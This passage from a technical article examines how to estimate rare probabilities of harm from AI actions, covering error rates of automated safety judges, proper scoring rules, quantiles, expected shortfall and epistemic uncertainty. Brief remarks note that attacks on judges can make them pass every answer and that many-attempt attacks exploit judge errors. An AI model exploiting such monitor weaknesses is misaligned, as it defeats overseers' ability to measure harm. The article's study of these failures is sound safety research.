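An error of 0.01 percentage points in f makes the estimate either a hundred times too high or negative. To estimate f with a standard error of one in a million, humans would have to check about ten billion harmless cases. If the true probability were 10%, assuming that f is 0.99% instead of 1% would change the corrected estimate only from 10% to 10.01%.

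The uncorrected report can still provide an upper bound on the true probability, p. Since z is at least sp, p is at most z/s. For example, if a judge catches at least half of the harmful cases, a label probability of 0.0001 means the true probability is at most 0.0002. But this requires a value of s for the particular harm. If the judge never recognises some kind of harm, s is 0 for that harm and there is no bound.

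*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, found this problem in practice. Its judge caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge flagged one case in ten, the study estimates that the true rate would be 29–56%. It calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration because it measured sensitivity for failure patterns rather than single turns of a conversation. In one of its datasets, the judge flagged nothing. The corrected rate then cannot be above zero, whatever the assumed sensitivity, so the study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative.

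The formula also assumes that f and s are the same for every input. When this holds and s exceeds f, an ideal system will at least rank actions correctly by risk, but if f or s varies, even the ranking can be wrong. For example, if the judge catches every real harm, an ideal system will report about 1.5% for an action with a 0.5% chance of harm and a 1% false-positive rate, but 2% for a harmless action that the judge wrongly flags 2% of the time.

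### How often automated judges are wrong

Recent audits have found error rates far too high for estimating rare harms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, compared a judge with a human annotator on 855 pairs of answers. In one comparison, the judge flagged 35 of the 772 cases the human labelled safe, a false-positive rate of 4.5%, and missed 4 of the 83 unsafe ones. In another, it flagged 112 of 678 safe cases, or 16.5%, and missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones. The judge labelled 34% of the cases in the second comparison unsafe, while the human labelled 21% unsafe.

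Even a much better judge could distort the results when most answers are safe. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked each of four language models 538 plain but risky questions in Chinese. The safest model gave unsafe answers to 0.93% of them, or about five. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would add about five false alarms, doubling the apparent rate. Yang and colleagues also tested seven automated judges on disguised versions of the questions, and no judge had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest false-positive rate. The reference labels came largely from other language models, with human experts checking a sample, so the measured error rates may also be somewhat off.

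High agreement between judges can be misleading for the same reason. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers. One flagged 21 answers as unsafe and the other flagged 19, so, given that agreement rate, they both flagged only 14. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge that flagged 21 on 91.6% of the answers. The two actual judges' Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.67.

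Judges can also err mostly in one direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while another did the opposite. One of the three, a model called Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one, so a developer who changes a judge's prompt may need to remeasure its error rates.

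A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) showed that minor changes that did not affect an answer's safety could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks on a judge could make it classify every answer as safe. A correction based on one set of answers may therefore fail on another set.

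*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that judges are on average only slightly better than chance when people are trying to make a model misbehave. But its 6,642 human labels cover only answers that an automated judge had flagged, which leaves out the many obvious refusals that judges presumably get right. The result therefore describes difficult cases and is weak evidence about a judge's false-positive rate on ordinary answers. The paper's counts imply that humans considered only 22% of the flagged answers harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped.

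The same study points out that attacks which try many answers can exploit a judge's mistakes. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flagged safe answers independently at a rate of 0.0001, it would flag at least one of 10,000 safe answers 63% of the time. The estimates by Angell and colleagues are also probabilities that a judge will flag an answer, and some are around 0.0001 or lower. A false-positive rate of 0.0001 could account for all of such an estimate, and Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error.

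## Quantiles, threshold answers and properties that no single loss recovers

Squared error recovers means, and a probability is a mean. Recovering a level that the cost rarely exceeds takes a different loss. For the quantile at level α, such as α = 0.99, the usual choice is the *pinball loss*:

L(r, y) = α(y − r) if y > r, and (1 − α)(r − y) if y ≤ r.

At α = 0.99, a unit of underestimate adds 99 times as much loss as a unit of overestimate. At α = 0.5, both add the same amount, and the loss is half the absolute error.

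To find the best report, consider raising r slightly. If the outcome is at or below r, the loss grows by 1 − α per unit. If the outcome is above r, the loss shrinks by α per unit. On average, the change per unit is

(1 − α)P(Y ≤ r) − αP(Y > r) = P(Y ≤ r) − α.

So as r increases, the expected loss falls while P(Y ≤ r) is below α and rises once it is above α. It is lowest at the α-quantile, where P(Y ≤ r) reaches α. For action A at α = 0.99, P(Y ≤ r) is 0.9 for every r from 0 up to 1, so the expected loss falls by 0.09 per unit until r = 1 and then rises by 0.01 per unit, which makes 1 the best report. For action B, P(Y ≤ 0) is already 0.9999, so the expected loss rises from the start and the best report is 0.

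The best report for B would still be 0 if the rare cost were a billion instead of 1,000. It changes only with α, jumping to 1,000 for any α above 0.9999. At exactly 0.9999, every report between 0 and 1,000 is equally good. A developer who doesn't know roughly how rare the harm is can't tell in advance whether a chosen α will be above or below the jump.

Another problem with quantiles is that the quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the individual quantiles. Ziegel (2017) lists this in the lecture slides *Higher order elicitability* as a standard criticism of quantiles in finance, where they are known as value at risk. For example, each of 200 independent runs of action B has a 99% quantile of 0, but the chance that at least one of them costs 1,000 is about 2%, so the 99% quantile of the total is 1,000.

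However, a quantile can be recovered after changes of scale that would distort a mean. Under smoothness conditions similar to those in Savage's theorem, the losses consistent for the α-quantile are those that replace r and y in the pinball loss with g(r) and g(y), where g never decreases. Gneiting credits this counterpart of Savage's theorem to Thomson and Saerens. A developer can therefore train on log(1 + Y) and reverse the transformation afterwards without changing the ideal quantile, whereas the same step made the mean cost of B look about a hundred times smaller than that of A. If g is strictly increasing and bounded, the loss recovers the quantile even when the mean cost is infinite.

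*Expectiles*, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987, are a compromise between means and quantiles. Their loss weights underestimates by α and overestimates by 1 − α, as the pinball loss does, but squares the errors. At α = 0.5 the best report is the mean. At α = 0.99 it is 0.92 for A and 9.8 for B, so the expectile does respond to the size of the rare cost. It is harder to explain, though. For B, the average excess above 9.8 is 1/99 of the average shortfall below it.

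### Asking whether a probability exceeds a limit

Sometimes the report is only a yes or a no, such as whether the probability p of harm exceeds a limit τ. Suppose that a false alarm, which means flagging an action that turns out harmless, costs τ. A miss costs 1 − τ, and correct answers cost nothing. The expected costs are

- τ(1 − p) for flagging the action, and
- (1 − τ)p for not flagging it.

The first minus the second is τ − p, so flagging is better exactly when p > τ, and the two answers tie when p = τ.

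The threshold τ depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 999 times as bad, then τ = 0.001, and an ideal system flags A, which causes harm with probability 0.1, but not B, which does so with probability 0.0001. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they are when a developer trains a classifier for accuracy, then τ = 0.5 and an ideal system flags neither.

The answer carries no further information about p. With τ = 0.001, the system gives the same answer for a probability of 0.0011 as for certain harm. Someone who later wants a stricter limit has to train the system again, because the old answers don't show which unflagged actions were close to the limit.

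Answers at several limits narrow the range. Limits of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 would place p within a factor of ten, unless it is below the last of them. The extreme case is to ask about every limit between 0 and 1. A reported probability q answers yes for all limits below q and no for the rest. If the event happens, the misses cost a total of

∫ (1 − τ) dτ from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2,

and if it does not, the false alarms cost ∫ τ dτ from 0 to q = q²/2. The total is half the Brier score, so training on the Brier score amounts to asking all the threshold questions at once, with equal weight.

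Questions about a level of harm link the threshold loss to quantiles. Apart from ties, asking whether a harm of at least 100 has a probability above 1% is the same as asking whether the 99% quantile of harm is at least 100.

### A test for whether a loss can exist

Osband found a simple test for elicitability in 1985. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of the two must have that value as well. Suppose the shared value is t, so that reporting t gives the lowest expected loss under each distribution. The expected loss of any report under a mixture is a weighted average of its expected losses under the two distributions, so t also has the lowest expected loss under the mixture.

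Mixtures arise whenever a system can't tell two kinds of cases apart. If each kind has a 10% chance of harm, the mixture does too, so the probability of harm passes the test.

An outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one that is certain to be 1, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25. No loss on a single report can therefore be strictly consistent for the variance.

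Expected shortfall fails too. Gneiting's proof uses a pair of distributions like these:

| | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cost | 0 (99% of runs) | 30 (99% of runs) |
| Rare costs | 10 (0.5%) and 90 (0.5%) | 50 (1%) |
| Expected shortfall over the worst 1% | 50 | 50 |

In 10,000 runs, half of C and half of D, the worst 100 are 25 runs that cost 90, 50 that cost 50 and 25 that cost 30. Their average cost is 55. The runs of C that cost 10 are no longer among the worst 1%, because every run of D costs more than that. Gneiting thought this result might help explain why so few researchers had studied how to evaluate forecasts of expected shortfall, despite its popularity in finance.

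A property can pass Osband's test even if no loss recovers it. According to *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020), Steinwart and colleagues proved in 2014 that passing guarantees a loss exists under certain regularity conditions, but some properties do not meet those conditions. One is the *mode*, which is the most likely value or, for a continuous outcome, the peak of the density. The mode passes the test because if two densities peak at the same place, so does any mixture of them. But Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode is not elicitable if the outcome can have any density. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) describes the mode as the first known property that passes the test without being elicitable.

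Gneiting had left open whether any loss recovers the mode. One candidate is a loss of 0 when the report is within a distance c of the outcome and 1 otherwise. The best report is then the midpoint of the most probable interval of width 2c, which approaches the mode as c shrinks. But at c = 0, every report of a continuous outcome has an expected loss of 1, because an exact hit has probability zero. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, a loss of 1 for any wrong answer does recover the most likely one, provided that any outcome tied for most likely counts as a correct report of the mode.

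### Recovering a property with several outputs

The elicitation complexity of a property is the number of outputs needed to elicit it, which is two for the variance. In *On Elicitation Complexity*, Frongillo and Kash argue that this number matters more than whether a single loss can recover the property. If there are n possible outcomes, n − 1 outputs are always enough, because n − 1 probabilities determine the whole distribution.

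Often far fewer outputs are enough. Frongillo and Kash prove that if a property is the smallest expected value of some loss, and the best report under that loss consists of k numbers, then k + 1 outputs can recover both the best report and the property. For the variance, the loss is squared error and the best report is the mean, so k is 1 and two outputs are enough. They also show that, under their technical conditions, at least k + 1 outputs are needed unless the best report already determines the smallest expected loss. The count depends on what qualifies as an output. The probability of the most likely outcome needs only two outputs under their definition, but n − 1 under an earlier definition that required each output to be elicitable separately.

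Expected shortfall has the same structure. Define

W(r, y) = r + max(y − r, 0)/(1 − α).

W is the pinball loss divided by 1 − α, plus y, so the α-quantile is also the value of r that minimises the mean of W. That minimum mean is the expected shortfall. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) places this relationship within a general theory of risk measures. For action A at α = 0.99, the best r is 1, and W is then always 1. For action B, the best r is 0, and W is then 100,000 once in 10,000 runs and otherwise 0, with a mean of 10. These means, 1 and 10, are the expected shortfalls in the first table.

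A developer could use this in two steps, training one output on the pinball loss and then a second on W with squared error. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a single loss can recover both numbers at once. Ziegel's slides give the general formula for profits. Converted to costs, with s for the reported expected shortfall, one member of the family is

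L(r, s, y) = log s + W(r, y)/s − 1, for s > 0.

For any given s, the best r is the one that minimises the mean of W, which is the quantile. With r at the quantile, the slope of the expected loss in s is (s − E[W])/s², which is negative below E[W] and positive above it. The best s is therefore the expected shortfall. Here are the expected losses for four pairs of reports at α = 0.99:

| Reported quantile | Reported expected shortfall | Expected loss for A | Expected loss for B |
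|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The value for A is lowest at its true pair, 1 and 1, and the value for B is lowest at 0 and 10. Changing the unit of cost adds the same constant to every loss, so it does not affect which report is best. The theorem requires a finite mean and a unique α-quantile. Fissler and Ziegel extend the approach to weighted averages of expected shortfalls at several levels, which become recoverable once the system also reports the corresponding quantiles.

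A joint loss can also distinguish a better-informed forecaster from a less-informed one when a calibration test can't. In a simulation Ziegel presents, a value depends on a daily signal that one forecaster sees, while the other knows only the overall distribution. Both give correct forecasts based on what they know. The uninformed forecaster passed a traditional calibration test of expected shortfall in 93.8% of 10,000 simulations of 250 days each, about as often as the informed one. When Ziegel compared their average losses, the uninformed forecaster failed in 87% of simulations and the result was inconclusive in the rest.

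Computing a property from several outputs works in the ideal limit, but a restricted model may not be able to get every output right. Hu and Kash (2025) study this case in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*. They drew 1,000 values from a normal distribution and fitted simpler families, such as Poisson and exponential, by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors on the means of Y and Y². In every test, the variance implied by the fitted model moved steadily in one direction as either weight grew. The most accurate variance usually came from setting one weight to zero.

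Action B shows how large the effect can be. A Poisson distribution's mean equals its variance, so none can match B, whose mean is 0.1 and whose variance is 99.99. With all the weight on the mean of Y, the best fit has a mean and variance of 0.1. With all the weight on the mean of Y², both are about 9.5. The second fit has a better variance, as Hu and Kash's theory predicts for this family, but its mean is 95 times too high. The right weights therefore depend on which property the developer needs.

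### Worst cases and the decay of tails

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no loss can recover the worst possible harm from a dangerous action. Suppose the worst case is 1 for action A and 1,000 for action B. If a system can't tell the two apart, the worst case is 1,000, however rarely B occurs, because the worst case of a mixture is always the larger of the two.

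This property passes Osband's test, so Brehmer and Strokorb needed a new argument. Suppose a strictly consistent loss existed. As the share of B in the mixture grows from 0 to 1, the difference between the expected losses for reports of 1 and 1,000 changes linearly. The report of 1 has the lower expected loss at a share of 0, and the report of 1,000 does at a share of 1, so the two must tie at some share in between. At that share the worst case is 1,000, so a strictly consistent loss would have to give the report of 1,000 the lower expected loss, which contradicts the tie.

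The same argument applies to any property that takes finitely many values, including whether p exceeds τ. In that case the tie is harmless because it happens at p = τ, where "yes" and "no" have the same expected loss. For worst cases the tie is a serious problem, because the tied reports can differ by any amount.

No single loss recovers the rate at which large costs become less likely, either. Suppose that the probability of a cost above t falls like 1/t² in one kind of case and like 1/t in another. Even if 99% of cases are of the first kind, the second kind accounts for most costs above t once t exceeds 99. For large t, a mixture always has the slower rate of decay, just as it always has the larger worst case, so the same proof applies. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very rare large values, relies on several measures of this sort.

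Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, worst cases and rates of decay have infinite elicitation complexity, so adding outputs does not make them recoverable. The main conditions are that each output is elicitable separately and changes continuously with the mixture. The mode is similar. In *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved that no low-dimensional set of suitably regular outputs can recover it. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) had listed this as an open question.

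Reporting the whole distribution only partly solves the problem. A strictly proper scoring rule does have its minimum at the true distribution, and the worst case can then be read from it. But a report with a completely different worst case can score almost as well. Suppose the true distribution is that of action A, and the report adds a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1,000. The reported worst case is then a thousand times too high, yet the regret under the continuous ranked probability score is only about 10⁻⁹. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that this happens with every proper scoring rule. If G is the true distribution and the report mixes in a small share λ of another distribution F, the regret is at most

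λ/(1 − λ) × (the regret of reporting G when F is true).

If the second factor is finite, a small enough λ makes the regret arbitrarily small, while the reported worst case remains that of F. Putting more weight on high costs increases the regret for a given λ, but a smaller λ offsets this. The same limit applies to current models that predict full distributions, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges for models that predict from tabular data.

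Brehmer and Strokorb point out that worst cases and rates of decay are often only a means of estimating something less extreme, such as a high quantile or an expected shortfall. A training loss can recover those, as well as exceedance probabilities. A developer can therefore train a system to predict the probability that a cost will be at least a million, but not to predict a level that the cost will never exceed.

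### Uncertainty about the probability itself

A user may also want to know how sure a system is about p. Suppose a system sees actions A and B equally often but can't tell them apart. The probability of harm is then either 0.1 or 0.0001, with an average of 0.05005. For a third action, E, the system knows the probability is exactly 0.05005. Researchers call uncertainty about p *epistemic*, and the randomness that remains when p is known *aleatoric*. A *second-order* report Q is a distribution over the possible values of p. Ideally, Q would put half its weight on 0.1 and half on 0.0001 in the first case, and all its weight on 0.05005 in the second.

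No loss that compares Q with a single outcome can bring about both reports. For a given p, the expected loss of Q is pL(Q, 1) + (1 − p)L(Q, 0). Averaging over the possible values of p simply replaces p with its mean, p̄:

p̄L(Q, 1) + (1 − p̄)L(Q, 0).

Since p̄ is 0.05005 in both situations, each report's expected loss is also the same in both. A report that is best for E is therefore also best for the unresolved mixture of A and B. More data will not help as long as each case supplies only one outcome.

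Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reach the same conclusion for outcomes with several categories and for numerical outcomes. The loss compares a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, and they attribute the failure to the fact that nobody observes the probability in between. They conclude that a system can learn this kind of uncertainty only in a Bayesian way, starting from a prior, which will then influence how uncertain the system appears.

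One part of their theorem is too strong. It states that a loss cannot even be proper if it is almost continuous and is lower exactly when the mean of Q gives the actual outcome a higher probability. The Brier score of the mean of Q meets both conditions and is proper. It depends only on the mean of Q, so it is not strictly proper, and the theorem's main conclusion still holds.

The losses that developers had proposed for this purpose show the problem concretely. One approach is to draw a probability q from Q and average its Brier score, which gives

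E[(q − y)²] = (q̄ − y)² + Var(q),

where q̄ is the mean of Q. The second term rewards certainty, so the best report puts everything on the single value 0.05005 even when the system can't tell A from B. To counter this, developers add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. The spread of Q then depends on the size of the penalty, which the developer chooses. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, observes that most methods have some setting of this kind, which makes their measures of epistemic uncertainty largely arbitrary.

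Two outcomes per case are enough to recover the variance of p if the outcomes are independent given p. The probability that both are harmful is then the mean of p², and subtracting p̄² gives the variance. The probability that both are harmful is about 0.0050 for the unresolved mixture and 0.0025 for E. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) bases a training method on this fact and proves that a system with calibrated predictions of pairs also gives calibrated estimates of the mean and variance of p.

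If the system's information determines p, seeing the first outcome does not change its prediction for the second. With the unresolved mixture, one harmful outcome suggests that the action is A, so the predicted probability of a second rises from about 5% to about 10%. The size of this change shows how uncertain the system was about p.

These pairs are usually hard to find. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) notes that the vast majority of datasets have one outcome per input, and that a model trained on them can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty without assumptions about how the data arose. Pairs are rarely available for serious harms, but they are easy to obtain when the outcome is a language model's own answer, since anyone with access to the model can sample the same prompt twice.

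Recent work also considers requirements on Q that are weaker than recovering it. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines *epistemic calibration* as the requirement that, among all cases that receive the same Q, the frequency of the event equals the mean of Q. This is stricter than checking the means alone, because two reports with the same mean but different spreads must each be right on average. But it does not test whether the spread is right. A system that gave every case the same Q, with a mean of 0.05005, would be epistemically calibrated on an equal mixture of A and B whatever the spread of Q. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses a stronger condition, under which the reported variance measures uncertainty about p.

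## How little squared error penalises mistakes about small probabilities

In the ideal limit, a system trained with squared error on the right indicator outputs the true probability of harm. Real systems don't reach that limit, and training does least to correct the mistakes that add least to the loss. Under squared error, these include almost any underestimate of a small probability.

The Brier regret of reporting q when the true probability is p is (q − p)². The log-loss regret is

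p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| True probability | Report | Brier regret | Log-loss regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.00020 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00000081 | 0.00067 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000081 | 0.00014 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000000098 | 0.00036 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00000001 | infinite |

Understating a probability of one in 10,000 as one in a million gives a Brier regret of about 10⁻⁸, one ten-thousandth of the regret from predicting 51% when the true probability is 50%. Under log loss, the hundredfold understatement gives nearly twice as much regret as predicting 51%.

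### Overestimates cost more than underestimates

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that the Brier score gives the same penalty for overestimating a probability as for underestimating it by the same amount. But when the true probability p is small, an underestimate can be wrong by at most p, while an overestimate can be wrong by many times p. The penalty is (9p)² = 81p² for reporting 10p, 0.81p² for reporting p/10, and p² for reporting zero. A tenfold overestimate is therefore penalised 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, and 81 times as much as ruling out the harm.

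If an event's true probability is p, a report of zero has a better expected Brier score than any report above 2p. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* with a true probability of 0.001, similar to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck. A seismologist who put the chance at 0.0021 would have a worse expected score than one who called an earthquake impossible.

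Log loss also penalises a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate. For small p, the penalties are about 6.7p and 1.4p respectively. A system would have to understate p by a factor of about 2,200 to incur the same penalty as overstating it tenfold. But the penalty for an underestimate grows without limit as q approaches zero, whereas under squared error it never exceeds p².

### Gradients through a sigmoid

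The same difference affects how fast a system learns. A neural network that predicts a probability usually computes an unrestricted number z, called a logit, and converts it with the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training changes the network's parameters in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss. The slope of q with respect to z is q(1 − q), so by the chain rule the slope of squared error with respect to z is

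2(q − y)q(1 − q).

For log loss, the slope with respect to q is (q − y)/(q(1 − q)). Multiplying by q(1 − q) cancels the denominator and leaves

q − y.

Suppose a harmful case (y = 1) arrives when the system reports q = 0.0001. The gradient with respect to the logit has a magnitude of about 0.0002 under squared error and about 1 under log loss, a 5,000-fold difference. If the system had reported 0.5, the magnitudes would have been 0.25 under squared error and 0.5 under log loss. So under squared error, a harmful case changes the system's parameters far less when the reported probability is close to zero than when it is 0.5.

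Both losses still have the same optimum. Averaging over outcomes replaces y with p, which gives an expected gradient of 2(q − p)q(1 − q) for squared error and q − p for log loss. For reports strictly between 0 and 1, both are zero only at q = p. But the squared-error gradient also shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0, however wrong the report is. Suppose a system reports 0.0001 for action A, whose true probability of harm is 0.1, and each training step subtracts the expected gradient from z. The report takes about 70 steps to reach 0.05 under log loss and about 50,000 under squared error.

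The weak gradient comes from combining squared error with the sigmoid. If the network output q directly, the gradient for the harmful case would be about 2 under squared error and about 10,000 under log loss. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) studies such combinations of a proper loss with a *link function*, which relates a model's raw output to a probability. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that every strictly proper loss has a "canonical" link, for which the gradient is the report minus the outcome, up to a constant. The canonical link is the inverse of the sigmoid for log loss and the identity for squared error, where the raw output is used as the probability.

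A loss paired with its canonical link is convex in the raw output z, so it has no flat regions far from the minimum. Squared error with a sigmoid is not convex in z. For a harmful case, it levels off at 1 as z falls, so it is nearly flat where the system is confidently wrong. The identity link avoids this problem but can give invalid probabilities, below 0 or above 1. A larger step size would speed up learning about rare harms under the sigmoid, but it would also enlarge the steps for every other case.

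### A weight for every probability level

The Brier score, as the previous section showed, amounts to asking whether p exceeds each possible limit and giving all the limits equal weight. Buja and colleagues describe a general theorem, due to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, Savage, and Schervish, that essentially every proper loss has this form with some choice of weights. Let ω(t) be the weight on limit t. A report of q leads to the wrong answer only for limits between p and q, and the expected cost of a wrong answer at limit t is the distance between t and p. The regret is therefore

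∫ (t − p) ω(t) dt, from p to q.

(The result is positive for underestimates too, because both the integrand and the direction of integration change sign.) A constant weight of 2 gives (q − p)², the Brier regret. Log loss has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is close to 1/t for small t. The Itakura–Saito loss, the Bregman loss that Wu and Hilton used to score estimates of tiny probabilities, has the weight 1/t², and its regret is

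p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

These weights treat small limits very differently. With a constant weight, the limits between 0.0001 and 0.001 together get a tenth of the weight of those between 0.001 and 0.01. Under log loss the two ranges get almost equal weight, and under Itakura–Saito the lower range gets ten times as much. The table shows what this does to the regret when p is small:

| Weight near zero | Loss | Reporting 10p | Reporting p/10 | Reporting 0 |
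|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error | 81p² | 0.81p² | p² |
| 1/t | Log loss | 6.7p | 1.4p | infinite |
| 1/t^1.5 | Between log loss and Itakura–Saito | 3.0√p | 3.0√p | infinite |
| 1/t² | Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |

Tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates are penalised equally only when the power is 1.5. Buja and colleagues found that the loss implicit in boosting, a method that combines many simple models, has a weight with this power for probabilities near zero.

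The Itakura–Saito regret depends only on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold error receives the same penalty however small the probability is. Wu and Hilton consider an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The squared error is about 10⁻²⁰, while the Itakura–Saito loss is about 206. With squared error, a method's score would have depended almost entirely on its accuracy on the most common of the rare events.

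### A version that stays finite at zero

Methods for estimating rare probabilities often return exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is undefined. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by transforming each estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it, with a, b and c chosen to minimise the loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the transformation requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment. They propose the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, which leaves the estimates alone and changes the weight to

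ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

where ε is a small positive number. The weight can never exceed ε^(−α), so the regret is finite even for a report of zero. Substituting s = t + ε in the integral shows that the shift is equivalent to adding ε to both the truth and the report. For α = 2, for example, the regret is the Itakura–Saito formula with p + ε and q + ε in place of p and q.

The power α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, α = 0 gives half the squared error, α = 2 gives Itakura–Saito, and values above 1.5 penalise underestimating by a given factor more than overestimating by that factor. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing estimation methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing the safety of products, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The last range is extreme. At α = 3, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times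 that for a tenfold overestimate, whereas squared error does the reverse. At α = 6, it is about 350,000 times as large. Reporting the true probability still minimises the expected penalty, but real estimates scatter around the truth, so a metric with α in this range will favour methods that err on the high side.

A third parameter, γ, sets how much weight rare events get when regret is averaged over many events. For a given relative error, the unshifted regret is proportional to p^(2−α), so each event's regret is multiplied by p^(α−2−γ). At γ = 0, a tenfold error counts equally whether the event is common or rare. At γ = 1, the same error counts ten times as much if the event is ten times rarer. The multiplier depends on the true probability but not on the report, so it does not change the best report for any event.

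Parulekar and Liu recommend setting ε to about 1% of the smallest true probability divided by the largest relative error of interest. If these are 10⁻⁹ and 10, ε is 10⁻¹². With α = 2, the penalty for an event of probability 10⁻⁹ is about 990 for reporting zero, compared with 6.6 for reporting a tenth of the truth. The penalty for reporting zero is roughly p/ε, so for an event of probability 10⁻⁵ it is about ten million. A few zeros could therefore dominate an average, and the size of their effect depends on ε. In their tests, however, varying ε across four orders of magnitude did not change how the methods ranked.

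### The price of emphasising small probabilities

Log loss gives an infinite penalty to anyone who reports zero for an event that then happens. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how people's language relates to their forecasting skill, uses the Brier score partly for this reason. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 were not uncommon in its data, and there is little reason to choose one of the many ways to adjust them over another, though the choice can greatly affect the log loss. Replacing a zero with 10⁻⁶ gives a penalty of 13.8 when the event happens, and replacing it with 10⁻¹² doubles the penalty.

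The Itakura–Saito loss has a further problem if the training data contain only yes/no outcomes. Apart from a constant, the loss is then 1/q + ln q for a harmful case and ln q for a harmless one, and ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero. If some kind of input never causes harm in the data, a flexible model can therefore reduce its total loss without limit by reporting ever smaller probabilities for that input, whatever it reports for others. Buja and colleagues show that this happens whenever the weight grows as fast as 1/t² near zero, and they knew of no proposed loss with such a weight. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem because they scored estimates against known, positive probabilities.

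Heavier weights can also make training noisier. A yes/no outcome with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), and the log-loss weight is one divided by this variance. According to Buja and colleagues, that makes log loss the efficient choice when the model can represent the true probabilities. Squared error weights outcomes at small q as if they were much noisier than they are, so it makes poor use of the few harmful cases. Itakura–Saito gives outcomes at small q too much weight. At q = 0.0001, its weight would suit a variance of 10⁻⁸, but the actual variance is about 10⁻⁴. With a sigmoid, when the model reports this probability, the gradient is about 10,000 for a harmful case and 1 for a harmless one, so the parameters can change abruptly whenever a harmful case appears.

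A harmless case wrongly labelled harmful produces the same large gradients. If the system correctly reports one in a million, the mistaken label adds 13.8 to the log loss and about a million to the Itakura–Saito loss, but at most 1 to squared error. With a sigmoid, the squared-error gradient is only 0.000002, so the label has almost no effect on a confident report. But a correctly labelled harm would have no more effect, because the loss depends only on the report and the label. Squared error doesn't protect against false labels in the ideal limit either, because it recovers the probability of the label just as log loss does, as shown earlier.

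A loss that emphasises both very low and very high probabilities can also work badly with a simple model. Buja and colleagues recreated an example by Hand and Vinciotti with 4,000 points in a square. A straight line separates the points above any given probability from those below it, but the lines for different probabilities are not parallel. The model they fitted could only produce parallel lines. Under log loss, its line for a probability of 0.3 was a compromise, far from the true line. A loss with most of its weight near 0.3 produced a line close to the true one.

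They then tried this "tailoring" by predicting diabetes from the medical records of 724 people, randomly split into training and test data multiple times. A loss weighted towards high probabilities did better than log loss at a limit of 0.95, was borderline at 0.9 and did slightly worse at 0.5. A developer who needs to know whether the probability of harm exceeds 0.001 could similarly concentrate the weight around that value. Such a loss can be strictly proper and finite at zero, although it would do little to correct errors far from that limit.

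### The case for each score on rare events

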